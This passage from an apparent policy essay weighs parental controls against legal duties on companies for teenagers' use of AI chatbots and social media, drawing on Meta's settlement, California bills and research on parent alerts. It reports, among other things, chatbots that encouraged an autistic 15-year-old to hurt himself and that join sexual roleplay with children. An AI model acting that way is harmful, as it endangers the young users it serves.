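| What differs between the groups | Limit still on, better-resourced | Limit still on, lower-resourced | Risk left, better-resourced | Risk left, lower-resourced |
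|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of better-resourced parents agree, and 50% of lower-resourced parents | 90% | 80% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Half of all parents agree, but only 90% and 60% of them manage to link the accounts | 82% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the first row, tired parents give in and poorer children face more risk. In the second row, the obstacles that keep families from turning on a parental control also keep them from turning off a default, so poorer children end up slightly safer. This protection is uncomfortable because it works by stopping parents from doing what they had decided to do.

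In the surveys, poorer American parents were more permissive than richer ones about some uses of chatbots and stricter about others, so the results don't show which row is more realistic.

The agreement also assumes that the person who says yes is the teenager's parent. Meta must check that a supervising parent is an adult and limit how many teenagers one person can supervise. But Meta has no good way to confirm the relationship, as EFF points out, so a 19-year-old brother could probably say yes in a parent's place.

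### The case for parental authority

Burtell and Thayer argue for leaving these decisions to parents in a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that former Trump administration officials founded in 2021. They start from the fact that families want different things. One father is happy for his daughter to ask a chatbot about sex education, while another wants his daughter to use it only as a maths tutor. A company or a legislature has to pick one answer for both girls without knowing either.

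On this view, parents have failed to control their children's use of AI because companies gave them neither the information nor the tools. The main example is a lawsuit by the mother of J.F., an autistic boy in Texas. His parents had banned social media at home and set his phone to block any app rated above 12+. The app store rated Character.AI 12+, so he could download it at 15. When he stopped talking and lost twenty pounds, his parents searched his phone, cut his screen time and brought in his therapist. They learned only months later that chatbots had been encouraging him to hurt himself.

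If one side's allegations are accurate, J.F.'s parents had the authority to supervise him, paid close attention, and had even found the right setting. But they lacked knowledge that no amount of effort was likely to give them, because it depended on an age rating that was wrong.

Burtell and Thayer propose two main remedies. AI companies would have to publish quarterly reports on the risks to children they had found, how often these occurred and how well the safeguards worked. Every child's account would also be linked to a parent's from the start. The parent could choose anything from a weekly summary to instant alerts, and write the rules in ordinary words, such as a ban on anything beyond what a PG-13 film would show.

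The proposal doesn't tell companies how to build their products, so it could still be useful after the chatbots of 2026 have been replaced. A rule about infinite scroll doesn't help with a product that has no scrolling, but parents who can see and change what a product does can respond to features legislators didn't anticipate.

Writing the rules in ordinary words would also spare parents the settings menus, though they would still need to know whether the chatbot obeyed.

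### The case for duties on companies

CHILD USA, a think tank that works on child-protection law, applies ordinary product law to chatbots. Developers know that chatbots can form attachments with children, join in sexual roleplay or encourage despair. Under product law, a manufacturer that knows about a danger has to design against it, and is negligent if it leaves the danger in place, whatever the parents did or didn't do.

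In autumn 2025, when ChatGPT's stricter filter still depended on a parent linking an account, CHILD USA objected that such controls were optional and easy to get around, and asked whether they might only create "the appearance of diligence". It wanted sexual roleplay turned off by default, and systems that detect patterns rather than single words, such as an adult asking a child to keep secrets. It also wanted regulators to measure how long a company takes to notice a danger and alert someone.

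A bill along these lines, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), reached Governor Gavin Newsom that autumn. It would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it, writing that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using such products. Eleven months later, when he signed the time limits and the other new laws, he made the child-safety advocates' argument, saying "Parents can't compete."

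### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to relying on parents is that many won't do anything. Burtell and Thayer answer this better than most defenders of parental controls, because they want parent and child to be linked by default. In the earlier example of a multi-step sign-up, that default would remove most of the steps at which families drop out.

It would not make anyone read the messages, though, and there could be many. Burtell and Thayer suggest alerting parents to words including "depression", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". A teenager studying *Macbeth* and worrying about exams could set off several alerts in an evening. If harmless conversations produced three alerts a week and a real crisis produced one a year, a parent would have to read 157 alerts a year to catch the one that mattered. Parents with the least time would probably be the first to mute them.

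The objection to company duties is that a company facing lawsuits will block too much or refuse to serve children at all. CHILD USA replies that a law can target specific behaviour while protecting access to education, health information and support for victims, and said that AB 1064 did this. Newsom wasn't persuaded that the bill was narrow enough. But OpenAI supported the 2026 chatbot law, saying that it combined protection with continued access. That suggests at least one large company expects to keep its teenage users even under a law with time limits and liability.

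AB 1709 requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or keep those users out. EFF argued that the bill defines "addictive" so broadly that it amounts to a ban. If the features are expensive to remove and young users bring in little money, a company could well exclude those users.

Another objection is that defaults put the state in the place of the parent. This objection is strong against Australia's law, which parents cannot override, but much weaker against Meta's settlement, which lets parents lift the limit for an evening or permanently. A legislature also cannot avoid the problem by leaving defaults alone, because the company's choice applies if nobody at home opens the settings. Companies have usually chosen whatever keeps teenagers on the app longest.

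Béjar thinks the settlement's content rules give Meta too much freedom, since they define unsuitable content largely by Meta's own standards. EFF thinks the rules constrain Meta too much, because any state attorney general could threaten to enforce those standards more strictly, for instance against posts about abortion. Both could be right, since Meta might remove health information to avoid an argument with a state while continuing to recommend videos that keep a 14-year-old scrolling.

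Supporters of parental authority and supporters of company duties agree on more than their slogans suggest. Both dislike controls that parents have to discover for themselves, and both want companies to publish how well their safeguards work. They haven't settled which settings a child should have when no parent has expressed a view. Burtell and Thayer say their case doesn't depend on where anyone sets particular safety thresholds, so they leave this question open. A strict default doesn't overrule parents who haven't made a decision. That seems a good reason to make the default protective, provided that parents who do have a view can easily change it.

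### What defaults could cost poorer children

A protective default can still take away something a child needs, and some of these losses would fall harder on poorer children.

Poorer teenagers rely more heavily on chatbots for schoolwork, and poorer children are more likely to say that a chatbot has told them where to find mental-health support. If a daily limit on chatbots cuts off both uses, a girl without a tutor or therapist may lose the only help she had that evening, while a girl who has both will hardly notice. Limiting companionship and entertainment but not schoolwork would avoid some of this, though a company would have to tell these uses apart, and teenagers would soon learn to disguise other conversations as schoolwork.

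EFF points out that some teenagers work to support their families. A 17-year-old who is at school until three and works in a restaurant until half past ten may get home an hour before Instagram locks him out, though he can still message his friends. The default suits teenagers whose evenings are free, and his mother can change it only if she links an account.

EFF says Meta has blocked educational posts about breast and testicular self-examination under its nudity rules, and removed information about abortion pills under its rules on restricted goods. It also says Meta has applied the nudity rules more harshly to gay and lesbian content. A teenager with a family doctor can ask the doctor about a lump, but poorer children are more likely to take such questions to AI, so a chatbot with similar filters would probably fail them more often.

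Meta will use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to link accounts that belong to the same teenager, who will get two hours in total across them. This stops teenagers from getting more time by opening a second account. But if two sisters share a tablet, Meta's software could mistake them for one person and give them a single allowance. The auditor will receive yearly data on how well the matching works, and errors of this kind would be worth looking for.

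Within a year, Meta has to check the age of every user in the participating states. If someone opens a new account and hasn't passed a check after 14 days, Meta will treat them as a teenager. People on low incomes are more likely to lack a driving licence or passport, and adults with neither have to use another method, such as a facial estimate. Users can try each method at most three times a day and six times in two years. Meta counts attempts across all the accounts it thinks belong to one person, so a family that shares a phone could use up its attempts faster.

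If Meta uses commercially available age checks, the agreement allows them to classify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. It sets no limit on how many adults Meta may classify as teenagers, although those adults can appeal. Even a 1% error rate would affect a million of every 100 million adult users.

Meta must aim to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours if the reports are written in English or Spanish. The target doesn't cover reports in other languages, such as Vietnamese or Haitian Creole.

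**Privacy at home.** To get the limit lifted, a teenager has to accept supervision, which shows a parent the usernames of the teenager's connections and of everyone who messages the teenager. The parent also gets a notice when the teenager first exchanges messages with an adult, or repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This is useful for most families, but if a girl whose stepfather hits her is messaging an aunt about moving out, supervision would show him the aunt's username.

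She can keep her privacy under the settlement by living with the two-hour limit, but not under Burtell and Thayer's plan, which links every child's account to a parent from the start. Parents can be violent at any income, so this isn't mainly a problem of poverty, but it could be a particular problem in foster care. Rules like Tasmania's mostly forbid foster carers to monitor a child's phone, so a carer couldn't properly accept the reports that come with the power to grant an extra half hour.

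Meta could fix much of this by letting an adult approve more time without seeing who the teenager talks to.

Some of these drawbacks apply only to certain defaults. A default that covers only the most dangerous content, such as sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old, takes away very little that a poor child needs. Time limits and age checks take away more, and it matters a good deal how easily a parent or adult user can get an exception to them.

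### Helping parents directly

Governments could make supervision easier instead of choosing between parents and defaults. Advice is the cheapest form of help. *Five Tips After Meta's $17B Teen Safety Settlement* (Murphy, 2026), published nine days after the settlement, sets out what parents "still have to do themselves". Articles like this help parents who read newsletters about online safety, and those parents are probably already better able than most to supervise.

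Structured courses have better evidence behind them, though mostly on younger children's behaviour, not technology. In 2013, Patty Leijten and colleagues combined 75 studies of parent training. Straight after the course, children with serious behaviour problems improved about as much in disadvantaged families as in others. Where the problems were mild, disadvantaged families gained less. A year later, they had gained less whether the problems were serious or mild, so they seem to have had difficulty keeping up what they had learned. A course on AI would have the further problem that the products change every few months.

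Parents may make better use of information they receive without having to ask for it. Peter Bergman, Jessica Lasky-Fink and Todd Rogers tested this in 2020 with a service that sent parents alerts about their children's progress at school. Fewer than 1% of parents signed up when they had to do so in the usual way, and roughly a tenth did when sign-up was simpler. When schools enrolled parents automatically and let them opt out, about 95% stayed in. Pupils' grades improved only with automatic enrolment.

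This is some of the best evidence for the plan to link parents by default, because the parents who had never signed up did something useful once they received the information. It is less encouraging for AI because a school already has the parents' phone numbers and knows for certain that a pupil missed an assignment, while ChatGPT's alerts missed explicit disclosures in the October 2026 test.

The settlement could pay for some of this. It allows, but doesn't require, the states to spend the money on digital literacy counsellors, youth crisis lines and after-school programmes, among other things. The guaranteed payments are about $1.2 billion a year, or very roughly $65 for each 13- to 17-year-old in the participating states. That would easily cover text messages to every parent in several languages, and perhaps a helpline whose staff could set up an account with a parent over the phone, but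 not a full training course for everyone. After-school programmes cost more per child than text messages, but they also provide an adult to look after children between three and six in the afternoon while their parents are at work, which an app can't do.
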